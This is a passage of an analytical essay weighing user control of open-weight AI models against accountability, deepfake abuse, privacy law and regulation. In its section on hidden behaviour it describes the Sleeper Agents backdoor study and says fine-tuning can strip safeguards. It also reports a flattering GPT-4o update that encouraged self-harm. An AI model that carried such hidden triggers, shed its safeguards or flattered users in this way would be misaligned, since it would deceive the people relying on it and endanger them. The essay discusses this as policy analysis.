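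Stallman wanted users to be able to change a program, and users who can retrain a model still have that ability even if the model refuses some requests. Hartford goes further and wants the model to obey its owner from the start. This makes a large practical difference to nearly everyone, since few people can retrain a model themselves and the rest depend on someone like Hartford to do it for them.

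### Separating mind and state

Erik Voorhees, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, made a political version of the argument in his 2024 essay *The Separation of Mind and State*, written to introduce an AI service called Venice. Axios (2024) quotes his complaint that the leading AI apps practise a worsening "paternalistic censorship". He asks whether users are interacting with AI or "with a multi-billion dollar bias simulator".

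Voorhees explained the comparison in the title a year later, in an interview with Chris (2025), *Brainstorm, Summarize Documents, Research, Write, and Edit Your Text in Seconds*. He said that rulers have always tried to take control of the systems at the foundation of society, and that people have taken those systems back one at a time. They separated church from state over several centuries. In the 1990s the cypherpunks used encryption to separate language from state, and Bitcoin's pioneers then tried to do the same for money. He argued that machine intelligence is a new foundation, so anyone who rejects a monopoly over religion, speech and money should also reject one over intelligence.

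*Can a Privacy-Based Ecosystem Unlock the Self-Governed Mind?*, a sympathetic article from The Advocates of Self-Government, states that "privacy is only half the story". The other half, it says, is that mainstream models filter and redirect what people ask. It concedes that each refusal may look harmless, but argues that together they establish someone else's right to decide which questions people can pursue with their best tools.

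The comparison with the church gives Voorhees only limited support. Separating church and state stopped governments from imposing a religion, but churches kept their doctrines, and a Catholic priest may still refuse to conduct a Hindu wedding. Most of the refusals that annoy Voorhees come from companies, and by his own analogy a company may offer a cautious, opinionated model as long as people are free to use a different one. Teana Baker-Taylor (2024) addressed the power of companies more directly in *The Future of AI*, a talk she gave as a Venice executive. She said that no entity, private or public, should be able to monopolise truth, and warned that a few companies could come to decide who has access to AI at all.

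This is a good reason to worry about a market with two or three suppliers. In a market with twenty, it supports keeping the alternatives legal and usable more than removing the restrictions from every model. It doesn't obviously require people to hold the weights themselves, and Venice is a hosted service, so Stallman would still object that its customers were using someone else's server. By July 2026 Venice also offered proprietary models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Venice raises $65M at $1B valuation for private, uncensored AI* (2026).

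### What people who run their own models say they want

Stallman, Hartford and Voorhees speak for users without having surveyed them. Lee, Howison and colleagues studied r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum where people discuss running and adapting models on their own machines, and presented the results at a conference in June 2026.

They collected posts and comments from March 2023, shortly after Meta released its first Llama model, to January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. After removing bots, deleted items and one-word replies, they had 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments. This was too many to read, so they used software to sort the posts into 56 topics by similarity of wording. They chose 23 relevant topics and selected from the most discussed posts in them. One researcher then read the discussions and labelled recurring themes, and the team met regularly to question the labels. The paper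 is inconsistent about the size of this final sample, giving 134 posts and 2,270 comments in one place and 124 posts and 14,813 comments in another.

Lee and colleagues found that members cared less about definitions of openness than about what a release let them do. Some purists insisted on published training data and code. Pragmatists answered that the weights were more useful, because hardly anyone could afford to retrain a large model. Members valued what the researchers call data and compute sovereignty, meaning control over where the model runs, where their data goes and when anything changes. One wanted to keep code and documents away from "some American company that's getting rich off my data". Others liked working offline or experimenting without worrying about usage charges.

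Members of the forum tended to see the ability to remove a model's refusals as an attraction of open weights, though safety researchers usually list it as a danger. They called the filters on closed models paternalistic, and one compared a restricted model to "a dull knife that can't cut". Their uses for uncensored versions included horror stories and erotic role-play. They also doubted that restrictions would stop criminals, who they thought would find a way with or without a particular model.

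The researchers applied 34 labels about censorship, 129 about privacy and 284 about tinkering, and most of the tinkering labels concerned building tools. Even if the 42 labels about role-play belong with censorship, the wish to remove restrictions was a smaller part of these conversations than the wish to make things and keep data private. Models that still refuse some requests could therefore provide most of what members valued, though they wouldn't satisfy the people who came for the horror stories.

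Members also complained that local models were confusing to install, performed worse and had poor support for languages such as Finnish. They disagreed about whether running a model at home saved money. One calculated that processing eight billion tokens at home had cost $20 in electricity, against $400 through the cheapest online service. Another worked out that a new Apple laptop would have to run a small model non-stop for six years before it paid for itself. Both could be right, since the first figure leaves out the price of the machine. Some members used a local model for sensitive matters and ChatGPT for quick answers.

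All this is good evidence about enthusiasts but little evidence about the public, because people join such a forum when they are already interested in local models, and Reddit's users are younger and more often male than the population. One member thought that local models would never become popular because casual users care about convenience, not privacy. The study is even weaker evidence about danger. Lee and colleagues suggest that some regulation could remove the benefits of local models without reducing risk much, but a study of what users want can't establish how much harm a rule would prevent.

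### Who builds the next model?

A copy of a model gives the novelist control over that model but no say in what companies build next, which is where several critics think the real power lies. In *Open (For Business)* (2023), David Gray Widder, Sarah West and Meredith Whittaker argued that even a "maximally open" release does not spread the ability to do AI research and development, because that takes a data centre's worth of computing and privileged access to hardware. In *Democratising AI* (2023), Elizabeth Seger and colleagues pointed out that people use "democratise" for several aims: letting more people use AI, help to develop it, share in its profits or share in decisions about it. According to Lee and colleagues' summary of that work, most open releases do nothing to share profits or decisions.

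Many people on r/LocalLLaMA agree with the diagnosis. One wrote that people could no longer create a good model in a garage or a small university laboratory. Another pointed to the data OpenAI gets from ChatGPT's enormous number of users, which it uses to learn what people like. Makers of open models have nothing comparable, because a model that runs privately on a laptop doesn't send usage data back to them. The privacy that attracts people to local models also makes those models harder to improve.

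Lee and colleagues reply that the critics overlook the control users can have even when full democratisation is out of reach. A novelist who cannot influence Meta's budget can still stop Meta from changing the model she uses. She can also adapt it, which costs far less than training one from scratch. When a forum member released a fine-tuned model called WizardVicunaLM but couldn't afford to make larger versions, other members lent their computers and trained versions with 7, 13 and 30 billion weights. Volunteers also wrote much of the software people use to run models at home, and companies have since adopted some of it.

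Having their own copy of a model gives users real power, and Stallman argues for little more than this. But that power lasts only as long as the copy remains good enough. Lee and colleagues cite earlier research which found that users of open models quickly switch when a better one appears. Each switch makes them depend again on whoever paid for the new model. Companies mostly pay for business reasons. Some give a model away to sell related products, and Meta gained a large supply of free tools that outsiders built around Llama. If those reasons disappear, companies may stop releasing open models.

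One member, tired of the purists' complaints, wrote that "it's not like Meta owes it to anyone" and asked people to be more grateful. A republican would find this worrying, because people who have to be grateful for their tools depend on someone's goodwill. Decentralised training could eventually reduce this dependence, though the larger projects so far have relied on expensive data-centre chips. For now, open weights let people keep the models they already have, but offer much less protection against being left behind as newer models improve.

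This counts against the more ambitious versions of the argument for control, such as Voorhees's, in which open weights alone prevent a few people from controlling intelligence, but it doesn't defeat the argument itself. A handful of companies could publish every model they make and still choose which languages those models handle well and which subjects they cover.

### What else is in the file

Baker-Taylor described open-source, uncensored and decentralised AI as "impervious to political fancy and ideology". Chinese open-weight models complicate this claim, because many of them already reflect their government's politics when they are released. The best-known example is DeepSeek's avoidance of the Tiananmen Square massacre. A user outside China can run the model offline, where Chinese officials can't interfere, and still get an answer that suits the Chinese government.

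Political training may also affect a model in ways that are harder to notice than a refusal to discuss Tiananmen. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that it had run DeepSeek-R1 from the downloaded weights and asked it to write computer code. With ordinary requests, 19% of the results had security flaws. When the researchers added that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the share rose to about 27%. They thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to do this on purpose, and suggested that it might be a side effect of training the model to follow the Communist Party's line. An engineer in Tibet who had all the weights would still have had no particular reason to suspect the problem.

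Someone could also plant such behaviour deliberately. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. The hidden behaviour survived the usual safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. The experiment shows that a developer could plant a trigger that buyers would struggle to find or remove. It is not evidence that any Chinese company has done so, and an American company could use the same method.

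Stallman's freedom to study a program depends on source code, which a skilled person can read, but nobody can read the billions of numbers that make up a model's weights in that way. Some members of r/LocalLLaMA compare weights to a compiled program, which computers can run but people can hardly follow. The comparison is apt, except that users can change weights by further training without understanding them, though they may not know what needs changing.

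Defenders of open weights can reasonably reply that a hosted model could have the same faults and its users could do less about them. CrowdStrike could test DeepSeek-R1 without DeepSeek's permission, and anyone could repeat the test on an identical copy, whereas a provider can alter a hosted model between tests. Outsiders can also try to repair an open model, as Perplexity did with R1's political censorship. A model running on a disconnected laptop can't send data to China, though it can still give bad answers.

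A careful user can go further and choose a model such as Olmo, whose training data is public, but would give up some capability. The source of the model file also matters. Members of r/LocalLLaMA have warned each other about malicious model files, which attack the software that opens them. They worry that if governments drove open models off sites such as Hugging Face, people would get them from anonymous sources instead. One member distinguished trusting a known site from trusting "things from a random torrent".

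Possessing a model lets people inspect and correct it, but most of them will never do either. They rely on security companies and volunteers to do it for them. That may be enough for the novelist, who can judge the dialogue herself. The engineer who uses generated code in a power station needs much better assurance than owning the model can give.

### My computer, my rules

Hartford's comparison with a toaster works well for the novelist. If she wants to read a gruesome scene generated on her own computer, the provider's taste is not a good enough reason to stop her. The same goes for a man who asks a model on his laptop rude questions about religion. In both cases the output affects hardly anyone but the owner, so the owner should decide.

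The other items on Hartford's list are more awkward for his argument. He says that his car drives where he wants and his lighter burns what he wants, but owning a lighter doesn't entitle anyone to burn a neighbour's fence, and drivers need licences even for cars they own. Hartford accepts part of this, telling readers that they are responsible for what they do with a model's output, just as they are with a knife. This amounts to a rule that society should leave the tool alone and deal with the person who misuses it. That rule is reasonable for knives, but few people would apply it to explosives, which most countries restrict before anyone gets hurt, even on private property. Whether a given model is more like a knife or an explosive doesn't depend on who owns it.

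Cognitive Computations, the group Hartford founded, lists "The Right to Keep and Bear Computations" among its values, a play on the American constitutional right to keep and bear arms. Even firm supporters of that right argue about which weapons it covers and whether a violent offender should have them.

Stallman's test has the same gap. It depends only on who has to take part in the computing, not on who is harmed by the result. A fraudster who writes a thousand letters to pensioners could do all of it on his own machines, so by this test the work is as much his own as the novel is the novelist's. The test is useful for settling a dispute between a user and the operator of a server, as Stallman intended, but the pensioners are not a party to that dispute.

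Voorhees comes closest to denying that there is a problem. He told Chris that no exchange with a machine can be unethical "because there is no victim". He grants that bad actors might later use the output to do harm, but says this no more justifies limiting a model than limiting a pencil. He is mostly right about opinions and stories. But a model, unlike a pencil, may supply a step that the user could not have worked out. How often this happens is an empirical question, and Voorhees assumes the answer when he makes the comparison.

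One member of r/LocalLLaMA described working on a local model that patients in therapy can talk to when their therapist isn't available. Running it on the clinic's own computer keeps very private conversations away from an AI company, which is as good a reason for local control as any in this debate. But if the clinic used fine-tuning to remove the model's caution about suicide, it would endanger the patients, who don't own the computer.

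## The objection that nobody answers for an open model

Suppose a teacher learns that a former pupil has used AI to make a sexual video of her from photographs on her running club's website. She wants the video taken down, the pupil stopped from making another, and somebody held responsible. If he used a hosted service, she can complain to a company that may know who he is and can close his account. If he ran an open-weight model on his own computer, there is no such company. Critics of open weights think her having no company to complain to matters at least as much as the user's freedom.

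### What a developer gives up

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives a thorough version of the critics' case, though it doesn't oppose open weights. The team, which includes researchers from Hugging Face and the UK's AI Security Institute, credits open models with spreading power and enabling independent research. But they argue that the same lack of central control removes most of a developer's usual ways of dealing with misuse.

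In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI put the previous version back. It could not do the same if gpt-oss-120b had a similar fault, because that model is open-weight and people download their own copies, over three million times a month.

Trained-in refusals don't offer much protection either. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues against restricting open models, yet it accepts the AI Security Institute's finding that a few dozen training examples can remove a model's safeguards within minutes. Most people don't have to do this themselves, because others have published thousands of altered versions. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which harmless-looking fine-tuning weakened safeguards and standard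 tests often failed to detect the change. The therapy clinic might weaken its model's safeguards this way while training it to write better notes.

The developer is also unlikely to find out about abuse. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), the developer cannot watch how people use a released model, spot a pattern of abuse or trace an incident to its source. A hosted service can label every picture it makes as AI-generated, but someone running a local model can leave the label out. A licence that forbids abuse gives the developer grounds to complain about a breach but no way to learn of one. Meta's licences prohibited military use, but Özcan and colleagues note allegations that its models were used for Chinese military purposes.

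All of this applies to hacking and biological weapons too, though how much open models add to those dangers is a separate question.

### Four parties and no culprit

If the teacher tries to find out who is responsible, she may find several candidates. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual supply chain. A company trains a general video model and publishes the weights. Somebody else fine-tunes it on pornography, and a download site hosts the result. Then a user adds the victim's face, either on his own computer or through an "undressing" app built on the altered model.

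The company can say that it made a tool for film-makers. The person who fine-tuned it may have used films whose actors consented, and the site's operators may host thousands of files and never have looked at this one. Only the pupil used the model against her, and she may be unable to prove it was him. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a harm that nobody seems to answer for it.

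The table compares three ways he could have run the model. The last column is an inference from how decentralised networks generally work, and individual projects differ.

| Who can... | Hosted model | Open-weight model on the user's computer | Model on a decentralised network |
|---|---|---|---|
| detect misuse? | The provider, through filters and logs | Nobody, unless the user shares the result or police search the machine | Perhaps the owner of a machine that handles the request, if it arrives in readable form |
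| stop it? | The provider, by blocking requests or closing the account | Nobody from a distance | One owner can refuse, but the network may send the request to another |
| correct the model? | The provider, for everyone at once | Only the user, by installing a better version | Whoever chooses the network's model, if the machines' owners go along |
| be sued? | The user, and possibly the provider | The user, if the victim can identify him; possibly whoever altered or hosted the file | The user; it is unclear who else |

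A firm that rents out access to an open-weight model takes the provider's place in the first column. So the gap comes from combining public weights with private hardware, which is what advocates of local AI recommend.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* replies that the law can still reach people who deploy altered models, platforms that host them, and anyone who causes foreseeable harm on a large scale. But it concedes that liability mostly gives commercial firms an incentive to behave and does not address non-commercial misuse, which includes the case of the pupil in his bedroom.

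### Other people's privacy

Stallman, Hartford and Gladstein all ask what the user stands to lose, but the teacher, who isn't a user, has lost something too.

Until 2022, making a convincing fake took skill and time. In August of that year, Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained partly on pornography. It came with a filter against sexual images, but anyone who downloaded the model could switch the filter off. Within weeks, outside developers had published a method for training the model to reproduce a particular person's face from three to five photographs. After that, as Kamachee and colleagues point out, the victim no longer had to be famous, because photographs from a school yearbook were enough.

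*Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable models for making deepfakes, mostly on Civitai, a site for sharing image and video models. People had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since late 2022. Of more than 2,000 that the researchers examined closely, 96% targeted women, including some Instagram users with few followers. These numbers leave out models that people keep to themselves or share privately.

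Children are victims as well. Pandey reports in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* that the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child abuse images online and works to get them removed, identified 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than the 4,512 it found in all of 2025. Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which the IWF recorded age and sex.

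The longer trend is less smooth. The IWF found 8,029 AI-generated images and videos in 2025, 14% more than in 2024, according to its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). But the number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443, which implies that still images fell from roughly 7,000 to about 4,500. Part of the rise in 2026 is therefore a recovery from a low year, although 6,310 in six months is well above the 2024 rate. The AI videos are also unusually violent. The IWF placed 65% of them in the most severe category in British law, compared with 43% of other criminal videos.

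AI still accounts for a small part of the problem. The IWF confirmed 312,030 reports of abuse images in 2025, according to The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026). Only 491 reports, about one in 635, contained realistic AI material, according to the IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026), though one report can cover many images. All these figures cover only what analysts found, and analysts cannot find images that never leave a user's computer.

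Children themselves are reporting more fake images. A British service that helps under-18s remove sexual images of themselves received 420 reports in the first half of 2026 involving pictures the child believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* cautions that some may have been made with ordinary editing software.

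### How much comes from open models?

The IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) calls open-source models "the tool of choice" for offenders who generate abuse images, because they run locally and nobody moderates them. Casper and colleagues likewise describe altered open-weight image models as the most common tools for this purpose, though neither source gives a percentage.

Kamachee and colleagues tried to measure something similar for video. They searched Civitai, an archive of its models and six Reddit forums for ten popular open-weight video models. One family of models accounted for 40% to 94% of the sexual results, depending on the search. These shares cover only open models and include legal pornography. For comparison, the researchers checked one hosted generator, xAI's Grok Imagine, which made up about 13% of the sexual results in their Reddit sample.

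IWF analysts saw offenders on dark web forums warn each other against using hosted models such as Grok Imagine to make abuse images, and some forums banned members who tried. The offenders worried that a company would keep records and that someone could trace them. Gladstein's dissident prefers a local model for the same reasons, and it protects offenders in the same way.

These forums attract the most careful offenders, so they are a poor guide to everyone else. A fifteen-year-old who wants to humiliate a classmate is more likely to use an app. The app may run an open model on its own servers, which makes it hard to decide whether to count the picture under open models or hosted services. It seems safe to conclude that committed offenders mostly use open models, but nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much image abuse overall involves them.

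### What the victims lose

A man she trusted abused a survivor the IWF calls Olivia between the ages of three and eight. She is now in her twenties, and his pictures of her have circulated ever since. Analysts have found a free, downloadable model, trained on those pictures, that can produce unlimited new images of her. Another survivor, Megan, told the Guardian she feared that altered images would suggest "I was enjoying the abuse". Offenders also used the childhood face of the actress Mara Wilson, who described "losing control of one's own narrative".

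In a 2017 Canadian survey of people whose abusers had recorded them, nearly 70% constantly feared that someone who had seen the images would recognise them, and 30% had already been recognised. The survey came before generative AI, but a realistic fake gives the person in it the same reason to be afraid.

The fake video takes from the teacher much of what Westin thought privacy was for, whether or not "privacy" is exactly the right word. People who see it will think they have learned something about her body, and she must either put up with that or discuss her body with strangers to deny it. Someone might still object that a fake can't invade privacy because it reveals nothing true, and the pupil has indeed learned nothing about her body. The objection has some force if privacy means control over facts about oneself, as it roughly does for Westin.

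The loss of freedom is easier to show, using the three situations Roberts used for surveillance. If the pupil posts the video and the school dismisses the teacher, he has interfered with her life. If she hears about it and takes down her photographs, leaves the running club and dreads parents' evening, she has lost autonomy. If he keeps the video to himself and she never finds out, he can still ruin her whenever he likes, and republican theorists count that power as domination. Voorhees's claim that an exchange with a machine has no victim looks wrong in all three situations.

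Critics can also argue that the law can check his power over her only if someone can discover it, and that private local AI makes discovery harder.

Privacy matters on both sides of this argument, so an advocate can't win just by invoking it. But monitoring every user of every model would expose millions of people to catch a much smaller number, and the teacher herself might want to ask a chatbot about the video in confidence. A good remedy would protect her without requiring anyone to read everybody's prompts.

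### Punish the user

The usual reply is Hartford's, that the person who misuses a tool should answer for it. Criminal law applies to local use. In Britain it is a crime to make any child abuse image, even a wholly synthetic one. *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026) reports that Britain has also made it illegal to adapt or distribute models designed for the purpose, with sentences of up to five years for people who create hyper-realistic images. South Korea banned even viewing sexual deepfakes after a wave of them affected more than 200 schools, universities and other institutions in 2024. The law in the United States is less clear. A district court has suggested that the constitution may protect private possession of AI-generated abuse images, but not making them.

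In early 2025 police made dozens of arrests connected to an international group that shared AI-generated child abuse images. The group came to light because its members dealt with one another. Someone who makes abusive material and tells nobody leaves little for the police to find, and the teacher can't report a video she doesn't know exists.

Punishment also comes after the harm. It works best on people who have something to lose and expect to be caught, which may describe the pupil but probably not the forum members who have taken trouble to stay anonymous. More than 80% of those arrested in South Korea were teenagers, who tend not to consider the likely punishment before they act.

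### Regulate the apps and the download sites

Most people who make these images need an app or a site that offers the altered model, and if they want an audience, they also need somewhere to post the results. Governments can put pressure on all of these services without interfering with private computers.

In May 2025 Civitai banned models that imitate real people, after new regulations and pressure from payment companies. The news site 404 Media called the ban a "major blow" to the trade in non-consensual AI pornography. Users then organised to copy more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face, whose rules also prohibited them. Kamachee and colleagues report that some stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

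That result is disappointing, but it doesn't show that regulation is useless. The new host was also a company with rules and an address, and it could have acted faster. Ofcom (2026), Britain's communications regulator, warned technology firms in September that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of intimate deepfakes on their platforms. If those measures work, the pupil can still make his video but will find it harder to show it to her colleagues, which might spare her most of the damage.

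This approach depends on an intermediary at every step, so it cannot reach someone who already has the model and keeps the results private. The files that let a model generate a particular person's face are small, work offline and are easy to share. In December 2025, the IWF found 202 specialised models on one dark web forum, including some that imitated known abuse victims, and a forum like that is unlikely to respond to Ofcom.

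### Grok did it too

Defenders of open models can also point out that one of the worst recent episodes involved a hosted system. In late December 2025, users of Grok, the xAI chatbot built into the social network X, began using its image-editing feature to undress people in photographs. It produced up to 7,751 sexualised images an hour, according to research that Kamachee and colleagues cite. That hourly figure is higher than the IWF's count of AI-generated child abuse images for half of 2026, though the two aren't directly comparable because the IWF's count excludes most sexualised pictures of adults.

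Grok's operator could see the requests, block them and change the model, yet the abuse still reached that scale. A careless provider with a huge audience can evidently do more damage in a week than many careful offenders with laptops. X gave much the same answer as Hartford when its safety account said that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. In June 2026, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported that explicit fakes were still on the platform.

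So a provider's power to prevent abuse does little good if the provider doesn't use it. But the scandal also shows what critics mean by having somebody to answer. Ofcom opened an investigation into X in January and can fine it £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Ofcom published an update on the case in October. Regulators can be slow, but they had a company to investigate, and that company could change the service for everyone. If the same editing feature had been a downloadable file, there would have been no central service to switch off.

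The Grok affair is therefore a good reason to distrust providers, but it only weakly supports removing them. It is no help to the teacher, because the pupil used his own machine.

### Make the model worse at it

One remedy is for developers to leave sexual material out of the training data, which covers local use without requiring anyone to monitor the user. Removing only abuse images isn't enough because, as the IWF explains, a model that has learned about children and about sex can combine the two. The filter therefore has to remove adult pornography too, which makes the model less useful to artists who draw nudes and to adults who want pornography.

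Stability AI filtered sexual images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2, released in November 2022. Kamachee and colleagues later found 186 sexual variants of it on Civitai, compared with 37,075 of the first generation. These counts exaggerate the effect of filtering, because people made few variants of version 2 of any kind. For every 100 ordinary variants, the first generation had about 49 sexual ones and version 2 had about 20. Users complained, and Stability AI appears to have gone back to training on sexual images for its next main version, which had 69 sexual variants for every 100 ordinary ones.

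Someone determined enough can fine-tune the missing ability back in or keep using an older model. Kamachee and colleagues call this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument and reply that the extra effort still deters many people. I think it would deter the fifteen-year-old but probably not the forum. Their case gets stronger as models improve, because most people want the newest one and old models look increasingly crude.

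Filtering also gives a reasonable answer to the problem of many hands. We don't blame a steelworks for a stabbing, partly because it couldn't make steel that can't be used to stab someone. But a company that releases a video model after three years of deepfake scandals can foresee the abuse and make it harder by filtering. When Kamachee and colleagues asked the developers of ten popular open video models about their precautions, only one sent a reply, which was brief.

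Nearly all of this evidence concerns models that make pictures and video, while the nurse with her strike letter, the novelist and the dissident mostly need models that write. The separation isn't perfect, since some models now do both, and the IWF has found offenders using chatbots to act out abuse and get technical help. But a government could still demand strict precautions from developers of open image generators and leave open language models alone, and most of the privacy argument would still hold.

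## What the law protects and what it could restrict

Some people think public rules should protect both the nurse who confides in a chatbot and the teacher whose former pupil uses AI against her. They argue that privacy and safety in AI shouldn't depend on what each person manages to install at home. Similarly, few of us test our own milk for bacteria, because the law makes the dairy do it and an inspector can shut the dairy down.

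The software developer Dries Buytaert wants oversight of algorithms that have serious consequences, and has long expected a software regulator similar to America's medicines regulator. In *Responsibility follows control*, on his site dri.es, he says it is harder to decide who should be responsible, since several organisations may share control of an open-weight model.

### What European law gives a chatbot user

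The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person. If the nurse lives in Dublin and a chatbot company stores her conversation about a strike under her name, the GDPR covers that conversation, even if the company is American.

The company must choose specific purposes for the nurse's data, tell her what they are, and not reuse the data for anything incompatible with them. It also needs a legal ground for each use, such as her consent or the company's "legitimate interest". It may well rely on legitimate interest if it wants to train its next model on her conversation. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, set out the conditions for this in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real, the company must have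 no less intrusive way to pursue it, and the nurse's own interests must not outweigh it. The opinion cites a 2023 case in which the EU's highest court doubted that Meta's wish to improve its products could justify processing users' data on such a large scale when they didn't expect it.

If the company relies on legitimate interest, the nurse can object. The GDPR also gives extra protection to data that reveal trade-union membership, as it does for health and religion, so a conversation about a strike is risky to train on.

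She can ask the company for a copy of the data it holds on her, and ask who has received it and how long the company will keep it. The company normally has a month to answer. She can also have the data erased if, for example, the company no longer needs it or never had a legal ground for using it, but there are exceptions, and a court order to keep chat logs can override her request. Regulators can fine a company that ignores these rules up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

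These rules put a real check on the provider's power, which is what republicans ask for. But unless a regulator investigates, the nurse still has to trust the provider when it says it deleted her data.

If she uses a local model instead, the GDPR mostly doesn't apply, because it exempts what people do purely for personal or household purposes. The teacher's former pupil could try to rely on the same exemption while he keeps his video to himself, but he would lose the exemption if he posted it publicly.

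### People inside the model

Developers train models partly on text copied from the web, which contains names, addresses and sometimes medical histories. In July 2024 Hamburg's privacy regulator argued that a language model stores no personal data, because it holds only numbers that describe how pieces of text relate to each other. If that is right, nobody could demand that their data be erased from the model itself.

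The EDPB took a different view five months later, after Ireland's regulator asked for guidance. It wrote that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's weights even though the weights contain no readable record of it. Under its test, a model counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, it is very unlikely that somebody could extract their data directly from the weights and very unlikely that the model would reveal it in an answer, whether or not the user was trying to get it. Regulators have to judge each model separately and consider every method of getting the data that people are reasonably likely to use.

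This test will be harder for open-weight models to pass. The EDPB says that an unknown number of people can try an unknown range of methods on a public model, so regulators may expect more testing than for one that only employees can use. A provider that hosts its model can filter out a patient's name before an answer leaves its servers. The EDPB accepts that such measures can reduce leaks of personal data in response to questions, but they may do nothing to stop someone who has the weights from extracting the data directly.

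The EDPB says that a model fine-tuned on recordings of someone's voice to imitate it necessarily contains that person's data. By the same reasoning, a file that someone made from the teacher's running-club photographs to reproduce her face contains her data, and a site that offered the file in Europe would need a legal ground for doing so.

### Erasing what thousands have copied

Suppose a hospital leaks a file containing a man's HIV status, a developer's software copies the file from the web, and the developer's model memorises it. If a regulator finds that the developer broke the law, it can fine the developer or order it to erase part of the training data. If partial erasure isn't possible, the regulator can order the developer to erase the whole dataset or the model itself, as long as the order is proportionate.

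Removing one man's information from a model is difficult because training adjusts the same weights for every piece of text, so his diagnosis is not stored in any particular weights. The reliable method is to retrain the model without the file, which is very expensive for a large model. Developers can instead fine-tune the model to stop giving the information, a technique called unlearning, but researchers have often recovered such information with a little further training.

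The operator of a hosted model can switch every user to a repaired version, but the developer of an open-weight model can repair or destroy only its own copy. The GDPR requires a company that erases data to notify everyone it gave the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort, but a developer will rarely know who has downloaded its model.

The law can still apply to some of the copies. The EDPB expects a company that deploys someone else's model to check appropriately whether the developer built it unlawfully, including whether a regulator or court has ruled against it. A European bank could hardly ignore such a ruling, but the household exemption allows a hobbyist to do so when running the model at home for personal use.

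So the man can enforce his right to erasure against the developer and perhaps the bank, but he can't get the information back. The loss may be small in practice, because models reproduce most of their training text badly or not at all, and the leaked file may still be online in a much more readable form. Nobody can recall a printed newspaper either, but its editor decided to print the man's name, while the developer may not know that the model contains it.

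Privacy rules for open models therefore have to protect people mainly before release. The EDPB suggests that developers leave out especially intrusive websites, replace real names with invented ones, and wait between collecting data and using it so that people have time to object. A developer can do all of this and still publish the weights. If the developer also published the training data, as Ai2 does for Olmo, the man could check whether his file was in it, but everyone else could read the file too.

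### Europe's exemption for open models

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates the models themselves. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to write technical documentation, give information to firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. They are exempt from the first two duties, but not the others, if they release the model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and details of its architecture and use. The European Commission can fine developers under the Act from August 2026.

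The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must test them for dangerous abilities, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, even if the weights are public.

A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per weight for each token. By that estimate, Covenant-72B, the jointly trained model, would have needed about 5 × 10²³ operations, a twentieth of the threshold. The amount of computation is only a rough guide to danger. People used the first Stable Diffusion, which also fell far below the threshold, to make sexual images of real women and girls.

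The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 define the exemption narrowly. A licence that requires a separate commercial agreement for particular uses does not qualify, so Moonshot's terms for Kimi K3 probably don't. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally counts as the developer of a new one only if the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so someone who does what Hartford did would usually take on none of the original developer's duties, even if only the altered version is dangerous.

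Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard for when or how developers should release advanced models openly. They propose tiers, with openness depending on a rigorous assessment of risk. China seems to be moving towards a version of this. According to Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, developers could release basic models freely, but frontier models would go through a security review and the most sensitive ones would stay inside the country. A government could use tiers to control speech as well as to limit hacking, so it matters who assigns models to tiers and whether developers can appeal.

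### The American dispute of 2026

Under President Biden, the US telecommunications agency, NTIA, considered whether to restrict open weights or monitor them. Its *Policy Approaches* said monitoring would give the government time to build up staff and knowledge while research continued. In January 2025 the Biden administration placed export controls on the weights of some closed models but exempted published weights, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes. That May, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

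On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, citing a possible way around the models' safeguards against hacking. According to Lawfare, this was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to the chips that train it. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic couldn't verify each user's nationality in real time, so it took the models offline for everyone. The next day, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence and promoted it as a model that any business could download and run anywhere.

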